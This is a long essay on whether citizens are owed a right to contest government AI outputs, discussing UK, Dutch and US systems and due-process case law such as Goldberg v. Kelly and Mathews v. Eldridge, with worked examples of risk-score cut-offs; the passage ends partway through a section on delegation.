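# Does a state that builds an AI model owe its citizens a right to contest its outputs?

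## What state AI systems produce and what it means to contest it

Governments use AI to work out who qualifies for a benefit, flag claims that look fraudulent, match faces with passports and answer questions about tax. A right to contest these outputs would let the person affected argue that a result is wrong, and would require someone with the power to change it to review it. Most legal systems already let people challenge the acts of officials in some way. People disagree about whether that is enough when an AI system did part of the work, and whether a state owes its citizens anything more when it built the system itself.

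US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total is a count of systems, not of the people they affect, so a tool for drafting memos adds as much to it as a tool for refusing claims.

### Rules, scores and texts

What a person can contest depends on what the system produces. The oldest systems apply fixed rules. Programmers turn the conditions in a statute into steps, and the program checks the applicant's data against them and returns "eligible" or "not eligible". *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), Angela Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of national legal systems, discusses one example, Spain's BOSCO program, which determines who gets a welfare subsidy called the social bonus. The Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative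 Discretions*, written by an Australian judge, says governments still relied mainly on pre-programmed rules in 2023. When a fixed rule gives a wrong result, someone can usually find the error, such as out-of-date data or a program that misstates the law.

To produce a learned risk score, engineers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing down conditions. The model then scores each new case by how likely it is to turn out the same way. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model on requests for an advance of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, describes its output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. Ferrari Zumbini points out that this reverses administrative reasoning. An official used to reason from the rule to the result, whereas an authority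 with a learned model starts with the result and must work back to the reasons.

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance and has trained such a model on its old applications. The model gives one applicant a risk score of 0.62, meaning a 62% chance that she is ineligible. The city refuses everyone above 0.50, so it refuses her. The score is closer to a statement about everyone who scores 0.62 than a finding about her. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often applicants turn out to be ineligible, then about 62 of every 100 applicants with that score are ineligible and about 38 are entitled to the money. The city refuses all 100, and she may well be one of the 38 even if the model works exactly as intended.

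The cut-off matters as much as the score. If the score p is the probability that the applicant is ineligible, refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p and paying is a mistake with probability p. If R is the harm of a wrongful refusal and P the harm of a wrongful payment, the city minimizes expected harm by refusing only when p is above R / (R + P). A cut-off of 0.50 is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A city that thought it three times worse to leave an eligible tenant without rent money would set the cut-off at 0.75 and pay this applicant, with the same model and the same score. Improving the model cannot settle where the cut-off should be. Ferrari Zumbini observes that officials used to make such choices case by case and now tend to make them once, when somebody configures the system.

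Staff may see a label instead of a number. The model in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* uses the words in a claimant's message to predict whether the claimant may be at risk of harm, and staff use its predictions to answer the urgent messages first.

A language model produces text rather than a verdict or a number. In May 2026 the UK government launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions in everyday language using some 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) stresses that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that such tools can make mistakes and asks users to check each answer against the linked pages. A wrong answer about childcare support does not remove a user's entitlement, but it may lead her to miss a deadline.

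Generated text matters more once it goes into someone's file. In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. A summary has no cut-off to dispute, but it can contain a false sentence or leave out one that should be there.

### From the output to the person

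An output usually leads to a recommendation and then a decision before it has an effect. In the housing case, the output is 0.62, the recommendation is "refuse", the decision is the city's refusal, and the effect is rent that the applicant cannot pay. In the legal sense, a decision is an act of a public authority that fixes or changes a person's position. If the system sends the refusal letter without anyone looking at it, the decision is solely automated, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. If an official relies on the score and signs the letter, the decision is AI-assisted.

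The Universal Credit model assesses each request as it arrives and refers those it rates as high-risk to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines the request. DWP mixes in referrals from a randomly chosen control group, withholds the risk rating from the employee, and does not reveal that a model sent the case. These measures are a sensible guard against automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. They also mean that an official who declines a request could not tell the claimant what part the model played, even if the claimant asked.

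DWP says this is not automated decision-making because a person always decides. But the model's output can itself cause a delay. Claimants whom the model rates as high-risk, and whom an official then approves, wait a median of one day longer than those whose requests go through automatically. The delay is short, and DWP notes that its other fraud checks cause a similar one, but these claimants have no refusal to appeal against.

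The argument about the asylum summaries is over how much officials use their own judgement rather than relying on the text. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. The campaign group Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that 9% of summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete, and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of those generated between April and July 2026. Both accounts can be true. A bad summary does little damage if every official reads the whole transcript, but the Home Office introduced the tool to save officials time on transcripts, which gives them a reason to read less.

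GOV.UK One Login, the account people use to sign in to British government services, has the shortest chain from the software's output to the user. To prove their identity in the app, users film their own face, and software compares it with the photo on their passport or other document. The result is "match" or "no match", and by default no human looks at it. The app handles about 100,000 of these checks a month, according to *GOV.UK One Login*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Certified tests found that the software wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine users. At that rate it would turn away about 140 a month, and perhaps more in practice, since the department lists poor lighting and camera quality among the causes of wrong rejections. These users can try again, answer security questions on the web or go to a post office, so it is debatable whether "no match"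 decides anything.

### Who made the system

The British state built some of the tools described so far and bought or rented others. DWP built the advances model itself and lists no outside supplier for the model that picks out urgent messages. The company iProov supplies the face check under contract, and the department can only assume what sort of faces iProov trained it on. GOV.UK Chat runs on a rented model, the same one that powers Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic. The asylum tools fall somewhere between in-house and outside products.

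A state can also commission a model, and the closest current example is the Dutch language model GPT-NL. Three organisations with public missions developed it: the research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. They trained it on the national supercomputer with support from the economics ministry. In February 2026, ICTU, a foundation that runs IT projects for Dutch public bodies, was preparing a trial with TNO and 27 municipalities. The trial would use the model in Gem, an assistant that tells residents about local services (Digital Government, *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem*, 2026). The interior ministry now leads the project, and public services are due to get the model first (Digital Government, *GPT-NL preparing for next phase*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from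 lab to live* puts the public budget at €13.5 million.

A state-built model is one that a public body designed or trained, or had others train to its specification. This label is hard to apply because most new tools consist of an application running on a separate model. Civil servants and consultants from Deloitte wrote the application in the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, which drafts lists of ways people might defraud a government scheme. The model inside it is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the government rents through Microsoft. The Home Office developed its asylum tools with the company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), and they also run on a rented OpenAI model. The application and the model may therefore have different builders, which matters if what the state owes depends on who built the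 tool.

### What contesting consists of

To contest an output or a decision is to argue that it is wrong and to obtain a reconsideration that can change it. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different result next time. If the city tells the housing applicant to pay off her arrears and reapply in the spring, it treats the 0.62 as correct, but she may want to contest it by arguing that the arrears belong to the previous tenant.

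She can only say so with any effect if she knows that the city used a system. UK departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, as the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Public Sector*. These records show that a tool exists, but not whether it scored a particular applicant. Open Rights Group found that the asylum tools have no such record and that claimants do not learn that AI summarised their interviews.

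She also needs reasons. Ferrari Zumbini and the national experts in her project considered a hypothetical case in which an online platform tells an applicant only that he is not entitled to a bonus. Nearly all the legal systems they examined would treat that refusal as unlawful. Telling someone "Your score was 0.62" would be barely better, since it gives them nothing to correct.

A person facing a refusal must be able to put her case, ideally before the refusal takes effect. Austrian law lets people intervene in an automated procedure before it ends and ask for a human assessment. Asylum claimants in Britain are worse placed, because they can hardly correct an AI summary they do not know about. A lawyer whom Open Rights Group consulted thought that denying them the chance to correct it might breach data protection law.

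Reconsideration has to come from someone with the authority, time and information to reach another result. If the city runs the same data through the same model, it will get 0.62 again. One Login mostly offers retries and other routes instead of formal appeals, but it does offer full reconsideration for driving-licence checks, where a human reviewer can look at a failed match and approve it.

Finally, the city provides a remedy by withdrawing the refusal, paying the allowance from the date of the application, and perhaps correcting the model so that the next tenant at that address does not have the same trouble. Ferrari Zumbini sees an emerging right to challenge the algorithm as well as the decision. She adds that for such a challenge to work, judges need technical competence, and procedural rules must accommodate technical evidence and protect trade secrets.

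### The legal routes and the main answers

An appeal asks a higher official or a tribunal to decide the case again, and that body can usually replace the original decision with its own. According to DWP, claimants who do not get their Universal Credit advance can appeal "as standard", with no separate process for the model. Judicial review is narrower. A court checks whether the authority acted lawfully, and if it did not, the court will typically strike down the refusal and leave the authority to decide again. Due process requires the state to give a person notice and a fair hearing before or after it takes something from them. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular challenge. The refused applicant would normally have it, but a tenants' association acting for everyone above 0.50 might not.

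There are three main positions on what the city owes this applicant. The first is that people must be able to challenge any consequential use of public power that affects them, and that a score which costs someone her rent money is such a use, whoever signs the letter. The second is that ordinary administrative law already provides this, because it lets her challenge the refusal however the city arrived at it. The third is that accurate systems and collective control, through audits, regulators and elected bodies, matter more to applicants like her than a right each must use alone.

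## The case that public power must always be open to challenge

American lawyers worked out much of the first position long before any welfare office used a learned model. It starts from the fact that citizens cannot take their business elsewhere. A tenant can switch banks, but if the city wrongly refuses her a housing allowance, she has nobody else to ask. People who hold this position conclude that because the city has that sort of power over her, it owes her a real chance to show that it made a mistake. Handing part of the work to software does not reduce that power, so in their view the city still owes her the same chance.

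Governments mostly accept this last step, at least in law. In the legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compared, an authority is responsible for an algorithm's mistake as if one of its own officials had made it. It is harder to say what counts as a real chance to challenge a decision and how much the state must spend to provide one.

### A hearing before the money stops

The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping the welfare payments of people it believed no longer qualified, and recipients sued. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. After the suits began, the city introduced a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city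 sent the recipient a letter giving its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped.

The Court held that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. It treated welfare as closer to property than to charity, because the law entitles qualified people to it. Timing decided the case, since someone whom the city had cut off by mistake could win later and collect the arrears, but until then would lack "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that a person busy finding food is poorly placed to challenge a welfare office.

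So the hearing had to come first, and the Court set out what it must include. The recipient must get notice with detailed reasons. He must be able to speak in person, bring a lawyer if he can find one, and question the witnesses against him. The person who decides must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original determination, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Written statements were not enough, because most recipients could not write effectively and could not adapt a letter to the points the official turned out to care about. The caseworker could not speak for the recipient either, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against him.

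Much of this carries over to AI outputs. The Court quoted one of its earlier rulings, which required the government to disclose its evidence to the person "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". If the city relies on a score of 0.62, the tenant cannot cross-examine the score as she could a witness. *Goldberg* would naturally extend to requiring the city to give her the nearest substitute: the input data, how the model used them, and an official who can answer questions about both. US courts have since applied due process to software in lawsuits by teachers in Houston and disabled adults in Idaho (*K.W. v. Armstrong*) over formulas they could not check.

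Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that some recipients were outright frauds, and that the government would now have to keep paying them until it had held a hearing, with little prospect of getting the money back. The majority accepted that some money would be lost but answered that the state could limit the loss by holding hearings quickly. Black also objected that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, with nothing to show "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, the Court weighed such interests again and ruled for the state.

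### What a hearing is worth

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a worker named Eldridge who received disability benefits. In 1972 the agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not the strained back recorded in the agency's file. His benefits ended that summer. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but by the government's own figures he would have waited more than a year for the result.

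The Court held that this was enough. To decide what process a person is due, it said, a court should consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguards would take.

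The Court put no numbers on these factors, but they work like an expected-cost calculation. Suppose the city in the housing example also re-scores tenants who already receive the allowance, stops paying those above the cut-off, and is considering whether to offer each of them a hearing first. Let d be the share of cases in which the hearing prevents a wrongful termination, L the loss from a wrongful termination, and C the cost of the hearing, including the allowance paid in the meantime to people who turn out to be ineligible. The city owes the hearing if d × L is greater than C.

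Suppose L is $3,000 and C is $150. If hearings prevent 6 wrongful terminations in every 100 cases, each hearing is worth 0.06 × $3,000 = $180 and the city must hold it. If they prevent 4, each is worth $120 and the city may skip it. The break-even point is 5 in 100. In the second case, the 4 tenants whom a hearing would have saved lose $3,000 each because hearing the other 96 costs too much. The Court said openly that due process rules follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and that money the state spends on protecting people who are probably ineligible "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

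The result depends almost entirely on the estimates. The Court assumed that Eldridge's L was lower than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on need and a disabled worker might have savings, a spouse's earnings or other public aid. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative and pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. If a wrongful termination costs a family like that $6,000, and a hearing has a 4 in 100 chance of preventing one, the hearing is worth $240, which is enough to justify holding it.

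The estimate of d was no more reliable. Eldridge's supporters counted only people who had appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration, and found that 58.6% of them won. The government divided the reversals by all denials, without counting corrections the agency had made on reconsideration, and got 3.3%. Neither figure includes wrongful denials that were never appealed. The Court thought such figures relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean the first decision had been careless. It put more weight on the fact that the evidence consisted of doctors' reports, which are easy to judge on paper.

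The state won in *Mathews* because the agency had told Eldridge what it thought and why, summarized the evidence, and let his representative see the file before the benefits stopped. An agency that conceals a model's part in a case cannot claim to have done the same. *Adaptable Due Process* lists other changes in American welfare since 1970: work requirements force some recipients to choose between attending a hearing and working a shift, few have a lawyer after cuts to legal services, and agencies now cut people off through automated determinations that are hard to challenge. It suggests that courts may have to reweigh the three *Mathews* factors.

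The case for a hearing weakens as the model improves. If the city's model wrongly cuts off only 1 tenant in 100, a hearing that catches every such mistake is worth $30. Under this test, the city would owe no hearing at all if its model were accurate enough.

Many who hold the first position think that result shows what is wrong with the test. Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), objected that the Court had focused on technique and neglected value, when it should have asked which values the due process clause reflects. Dignity is one of them, and the three factors leave it out. If the city takes a tenant's rent money without hearing from her, it wrongs her even if the model was right, and a lower error rate does not lessen the wrong. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) makes a related argument, that nobody should induce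 vulnerable people to give up basic rights on the basis of a utilitarian projection that they would be better off.

An appeal to dignity sets no limit on how much process the city must provide, and could justify a lawyer for every parking fine. The three factors do set a limit, even if a disputable one. A hearing that never changes anything is not obviously respectful either. The best reply is probably that dignity requires a minimum, which is that someone with the power to change the result listens and gives an answer, and that the three factors determine what the state adds beyond that. The majority in *Goldberg* came close to this view. It spoke of the nation's commitment to people's dignity and well-being, but required only "minimum procedural safeguards" before benefits were cut off, well short of a trial.

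### What software does to a hearing

The argument so far applies equally to a city that doesn't use computers. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Keats Citron argued that automation weakens hearings, so a state that automates its decisions but keeps its old procedures gives people less protection than before.

When an American agency decides one person's case, it must give her notice and a hearing. When it makes a general rule, it need not hold individual hearings, but it must let the public comment. Citron argued that software that decides benefits claims both decides individual cases and makes general rules, without the safeguards of either process. Programmers cannot put a statute into code without interpreting it, and their interpretation then binds everyone. Her example is the federal food stamp law, which limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help,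 subject to six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might well code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, and the public would have had no chance to object.

In September 2004, Colorado launched a benefits system that went on to issue hundreds of thousands of incorrect eligibility decisions and payments, many of them because programmers had mistranslated rules. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year after it, against a national rate of 5.5%. This before-and-after comparison covers one troubled project, so it is weak evidence of how well a competent agency would do. The more lasting problem was that, after years of repairs, a claimant still could not tell whether a wrong result came from a wrong fact about her or a wrong rule in the code. The hearing required by *Goldberg* works well for factual mistakes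 but is nearly useless for coding mistakes, because the official who hears the case can see her payslips but not the rule in the code.

Citron also found that hearing officers are prone to automation bias, and that claimants in Colorado and Texas had little to counter it with because the systems there kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Some people never got a hearing. A federal system for tracing parents who owed child support sometimes identified the wrong person, and some of those people lost part of their wages before anyone told them about the debt.

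An expert who examined the code could find a mistranslated rule, but the three factors lead to a perverse result here. Suppose the examination costs $90,000 and the tenant stands to lose $3,000. A court that weighs her case by itself will refuse. But the same rule applies to everyone, and if it has wrongly cut off 400 tenants, the loss is $1.2 million. The examination would be worth paying for even if only one in ten such examinations found a flaw like that, since a tenth of $1.2 million is $120,000. Citron makes the same point without figures, arguing that the *Mathews* test compares the cost and benefit of one more hearing and cannot account for a large one-off cost whose benefit builds up over thousands of cases.

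This objection is stronger than the one from dignity, because a judge who cares only about costs and benefits should accept it. But if examining the code benefits 400 people, it is not clear that one of them should have to sue for it. Citron wanted quality control by the agency to replace part of what hearings used to do. She also wanted records that would let a notice give the real grounds for a result, and a warning to hearing officers about their trust in computers.

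### Rules, standards and grounds

Procedures for contesting AI decisions can take different forms. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that US proposals relied too heavily on checking systems in advance, and that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. They classify contestation procedures in two ways. A law can set out the steps in detail (a rule) or only in general terms (a standard). It can also cover procedure alone, or define what a person is entitled to as well, so that she knows what she must prove to win.

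Crossing the two gives four types, and each already exists somewhere:

- *A detailed procedure without substantive rights.* Under US copyright law, a website that removes a user's video after a complaint must put it back within a fixed time if the user objects and the complainant does not sue.
- *A general standard without substantive rights.* The GDPR grants a right to contest certain automated decisions and says little about how.
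- *A detailed procedure with substantive rights.* US credit card law lists what counts as a billing error and gives the bank deadlines for dealing with one.
- *A general standard with substantive rights.* Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can have search engines remove links about them, subject to a loose balance against the public interest.

A bare right to contest lets the city, the tenant's opponent in the dispute, decide what contesting involves. Detailed steps protect her from that, but the city can follow every step and still change nothing. She is best off with both fixed steps and defined grounds, such as a rule that the city must reverse any refusal based on a previous tenant's arrears. However, legislators have to foresee the mistakes, and a learned model can make mistakes that nobody listed.

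### Contesting the algorithm itself

Ferrari Zumbini and the national experts in her project compared legal systems across much of western Europe, Estonia, the United States and China, and found none that exempts machine decisions from judicial review. This is good evidence that lawyers in very different places think it obvious that public power must be open to challenge. It is weaker evidence that people can use the right, because the experts were largely reporting the law and applying it to hypothetical cases. Chinese law, for example, lets individuals reject decisions that a machine has made alone, but nobody there has won a court case to obtain information about a public authority's algorithm. In 2022 officials in Henan province manipulated a Covid tracking system to give high-risk status to hundreds of people who were planning to protest over a financial scandal. That status banned them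 from travelling, and no court annulled it.

Some judges have gone further and reviewed the algorithm along with the decision. In the best-known case, Italy hired teachers through a national recruitment plan under a 2015 school reform and used software to match them with posts. Teachers sued, complaining that the software had sent them to distant provinces without regard for their stated preferences. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, dealt with the software in two rulings.

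In the first, no. 2270 of April 2019, the court thought software well suited to sorting large numbers of standard applications. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative act, a general rule that people had written and put into mathematical form. The people affected therefore had to be able to understand the rule, and a judge had to be able to review it in full. Nobody could explain how the program had allocated the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure unlawful, so the teachers did not have to show that the result was wrong.

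The second ruling, no. 8472 of December 2019, set out three principles. The person must be able to learn that an automated process exists and what logic it follows, even if the software's supplier wants to keep this confidential. The algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision, so a human must be able to check and overrule it. The authority must also guard against discrimination, which includes correcting faulty data. Other Italian courts have ruled similarly. Ferrari Zumbini cites a 2022 judgment from Naples, which held that using an algorithm does not reduce an authority's duty to give reasons.

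These rulings are the first position's best precedent, but they have limits. The teachers' software applied fixed rules, so an explanation existed, though the ministry failed to give it. A learned model may have no comparable rule to disclose. A teacher who wins because the process was opaque gets an annulment, which may not bring her the post she wanted.

Ferrari Zumbini calls the emerging right to challenge the algorithm itself a "right to algorithmic appeal". It is less of a novelty than it sounds. Lawyers have long been able to attack an individual measure by arguing that the general act underneath it is unlawful, as when a landowner fights a refused building permit by attacking the zoning plan. Her phrase describes a trend, however, and she makes its effectiveness depend on five conditions:

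1. The person knows that an algorithm was involved.
2. She can get the information she needs to challenge the decision and the algorithm, such as the data and the code.
3. The judges have the competence and technical help to deal with the case.
4. The rules of procedure can accommodate technical evidence and protect trade secrets.
5. Suitable remedies are available.

If any of these conditions is missing, the others may be worth very little. The first is missing for British asylum claimants who do not learn that software summarized their interviews. France does better on this condition, because its authorities must state in a decision that they used an algorithm, or the decision is void. Martina Conticelli writes in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026), a companion chapter to Ferrari Zumbini's, that the second condition often fails in the United States. When a private company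 wrote the program, its interest in secrecy generally prevails over a claimant's interest in seeing it.

### Outputs that decide nothing

The argument so far concerns decisions. *Goldberg* was about cutting off money, and the Italian teachers had received postings. Many state AI systems, such as GOV.UK Chat, produce only information, and the argument may not apply to them. A citizen who gets bad advice from a help-desk clerk does not get a hearing about it. An authority that had to reconsider every summary, ranking and draft on demand would probably stop producing them, and some of them help people.

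Holders of the first position can reply that "only informs" covers several different situations and can be misleading, as one of Conticelli's hypothetical cases shows. A woman applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program considers population density, traffic, the local economy and her own circumstances, and gives a negative opinion. The local authority refuses the licence, mentioning only the opinion and adding that a licence would be against the public interest, and will not disclose the program. Although the program formally only advised, Conticelli observes that its opinion left no alternative in practice. The refusal would be unlawful in nearly all the legal systems in the comparison, for the same reason as the unexplained refusal of a bonus. The applicant does not need a separate right to contest the opinion, so long as she can challenge it, like any other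 evidence, when she contests the refusal.

Other outputs affect people without leading to a refusal, such as the high-risk ratings that delay some Universal Credit advances by about a day. Many people who hold this position dislike the *Mathews* balance, but it helps them here because it lets the duty shrink with the stakes instead of disappearing. If a day's delay costs a claimant $10, she has no case for a $150 hearing, but she does have a case for being told in a sentence that a check caused the delay and whom to ask if it keeps happening. That sentence would cost the department next to nothing.

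That leaves outputs like the chatbot's answer, which no official uses and which affect a person only if she acts on them. A hearing about such an answer seems unlikely to achieve much, and the position loses little by not demanding one. If a parent misses a deadline because of the chatbot and the department rejects her claim as late, she needs to contest the rejection, using the chatbot's answer as evidence. To do that, she must be able to show what it told her.

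## The case that ordinary administrative law is enough

People who hold the second position think every case can work like that of the parent whom the chatbot misled, where the person contests the decision and the output is only evidence. A score of 0.62 does not affect the housing applicant until the city refuses her, and the law already lets her challenge the refusal on the grounds that the city misread the rules, got a fact wrong, ignored something relevant, treated her unfairly or reached a result that no sensible authority would have reached. Those grounds apply whether an official or a model did the work, so on this view a separate right to contest the score would add very little.

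Focusing on the decision also stops an authority from blaming its software. In May 2026 a US federal court ruled on the mass cancellation of grants by the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship and museums. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how two staff members from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They adopted its answers, and more than 1,400 grants ended. The government argued that ChatGPT had merely supplied "context". The court disagreed because the staff had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

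The grant holders won without any special right to contest ChatGPT's output. But their case was unusually easy. The judge relied on free speech and equal protection rather than ordinary administrative law, and the staff had typed their unlawful criterion into a chat window. A learned risk score rarely comes with such clear evidence of motive.

### Giving reasons for a model's result

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, examined the main legal doctrines that a US agency might breach by using machine learning, and concluded that responsible use "can comfortably fit" within them. The duty to give reasons looks like the hardest to satisfy. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts strike down agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court said in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the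 problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It is not obvious how an agency could pass if nobody can explain in plain words why a model gave an applicant a particular score.

Coglianese and Lehr think the "black box" label is misleading. Engineers know which inputs a model uses, what they set it to optimize and by what method, and they can describe all of this mathematically. They cannot turn that description into an intuitive causal explanation, but courts have never insisted on one. Courts expect an agency to explain and justify its choice of model, and then they usually defer, especially on technical predictions. The Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact, because judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

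The same sentence in that ruling contrasts scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact", and whether a tenant qualifies for an allowance looks much more like a finding of fact. The argument from deference is therefore stronger for a rule about nuclear waste than for the housing applicant. Her protection has to come mainly from due process, which Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, considered in more detail. They thought an agency could probably satisfy it with three disclosures:

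1. the data it holds about the person, so that she can correct it;
2. how often the model is wrong on test cases;
3. proof that the agency applied the announced model to her case correctly.

For the third, an agency can publish a sealed digital fingerprint of its model in advance and later prove that it used that same model, without revealing the model's contents.

The first disclosure would probably solve the housing applicant's problem, since she would see the previous tenant's arrears on her record. The other two would help her less, because an error rate describes the model's performance on everyone, and proof of correct operation would show only that the city treats every applicant with those data the same way, including the ones it gets wrong.

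Coglianese and Lehr compare an AI model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalizes a business for storing food too warm only has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly. But a thermometer measures the food itself, while a risk score is based on how similar applicants turned out. Acting on the score is more like penalizing a restaurant because restaurants of its type tend to store food too warm.

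The main example of judicial review cited for this view, *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, also shows how lenient that review can be. A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered, relying on a statistical model that estimated a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. The agency had chosen the model after more than ten thousand trial runs, and Alaska complained that it had not explained why it preferred this model to the alternatives. The court upheld the listing. Nobody had proposed a better method, and it was not enough that the state could "poke some holes in the agency's models". The judge did not ask for the underlying data. Other courts have been stricter. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, by De Bellis, mentions a New York case in which an algorithm reassessed property values, but owners whose property had lost value did not get lower taxes. A judge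 could see that this was arbitrary without understanding the algorithm.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, also objects that an AI model asked to explain its recommendation may not give the reason that actually led to it. Coglianese and Lehr would answer that judges do not look inside officials' minds either. That is true, but a judge can catch an official giving a false reason and draw conclusions from it. An official who passes on a language model's plausible explanation may honestly believe it, even if it had nothing to do with the model's recommendation.

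Coglianese has since set a limit of his own in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that an agency can rely on a tool it has properly tested, and that refusing to use one proven better than people would itself be arbitrary. But he says an agency cannot defend a policy merely by citing a chatbot. ChatGPT will readily recommend lowering the US ozone standard from 70 to 60 parts per billion, but the government sets one such standard at a time, so there is no track record to test the advice against. The city, by contrast, decides thousands of similar housing claims and can check how well its model performs. On this argument, the 0.62 can be lawful if the city has properly tested the model.

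### What an English authority must find out

English law puts more weight on what the decision-maker knew. In the leading case, *Tameside*, decided by the House of Lords in 1976, a newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time for the new school year, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

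The second question is now known as the *Tameside* duty, and courts apply it leniently. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) traces the threshold to the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, in which the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. A claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just that more inquiry would have been sensible. In other words, the missing information must have been so central that deciding without it was irrational. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

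Huq argues that when an official relies on an AI recommendation, the authority's duty to inquire covers the system as well as the case. The authority should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and it should look harder the more it depends on the result. This would matter most when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, because the UK GDPR's specific safeguards for automated decisions do not apply then.

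Paul Craig had already argued, in the 2025 edition of his standard textbook on English administrative law, that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts that a test of irrationality is strict enough, and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because what a rational authority needs to know depends on the circumstances, and a model's reliability becomes central when the authority relies heavily on it.

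The gap between Huq's and Craig's approaches is easiest to see in the housing case. If the city never tested its model and refuses everyone above 0.50, it would probably lose on both, since the score is nearly all it has to go on. But suppose the city ran one test, found that the model was right 88% of the time, and did not check its accuracy for people who have just moved into a flat with someone else's debts attached to it. That check would have been sensible, but under *Plantagenet Alliance* that is not enough to make skipping it unlawful. The applicant would struggle on Huq's approach and have a better chance on Craig's. Craig's worry seems right for cases like hers, because most authorities will do some testing and the dispute will be about whether it was good enough.

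Lord Diplock's first question may help her more than the second. Under the statute, her entitlement presumably depends on whether she meets the conditions for the allowance. If the city asked only whether applicants like her usually fail them, it arguably asked the wrong question. The city would reply that it decides facts on the balance of probabilities, and that 62% is more than half. A court would then have to decide whether a statistic about other people is evidence about her at all, and I do not see why it would need a new right to do that.

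### Keeping the judgement with officials

An older rule on delegation limits how far an authority can leave its decisions to software. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that whoever is given a power must exercise it unless the law allows delegation, so a court might find it unlawful for a computer, in effect, to take the decision.

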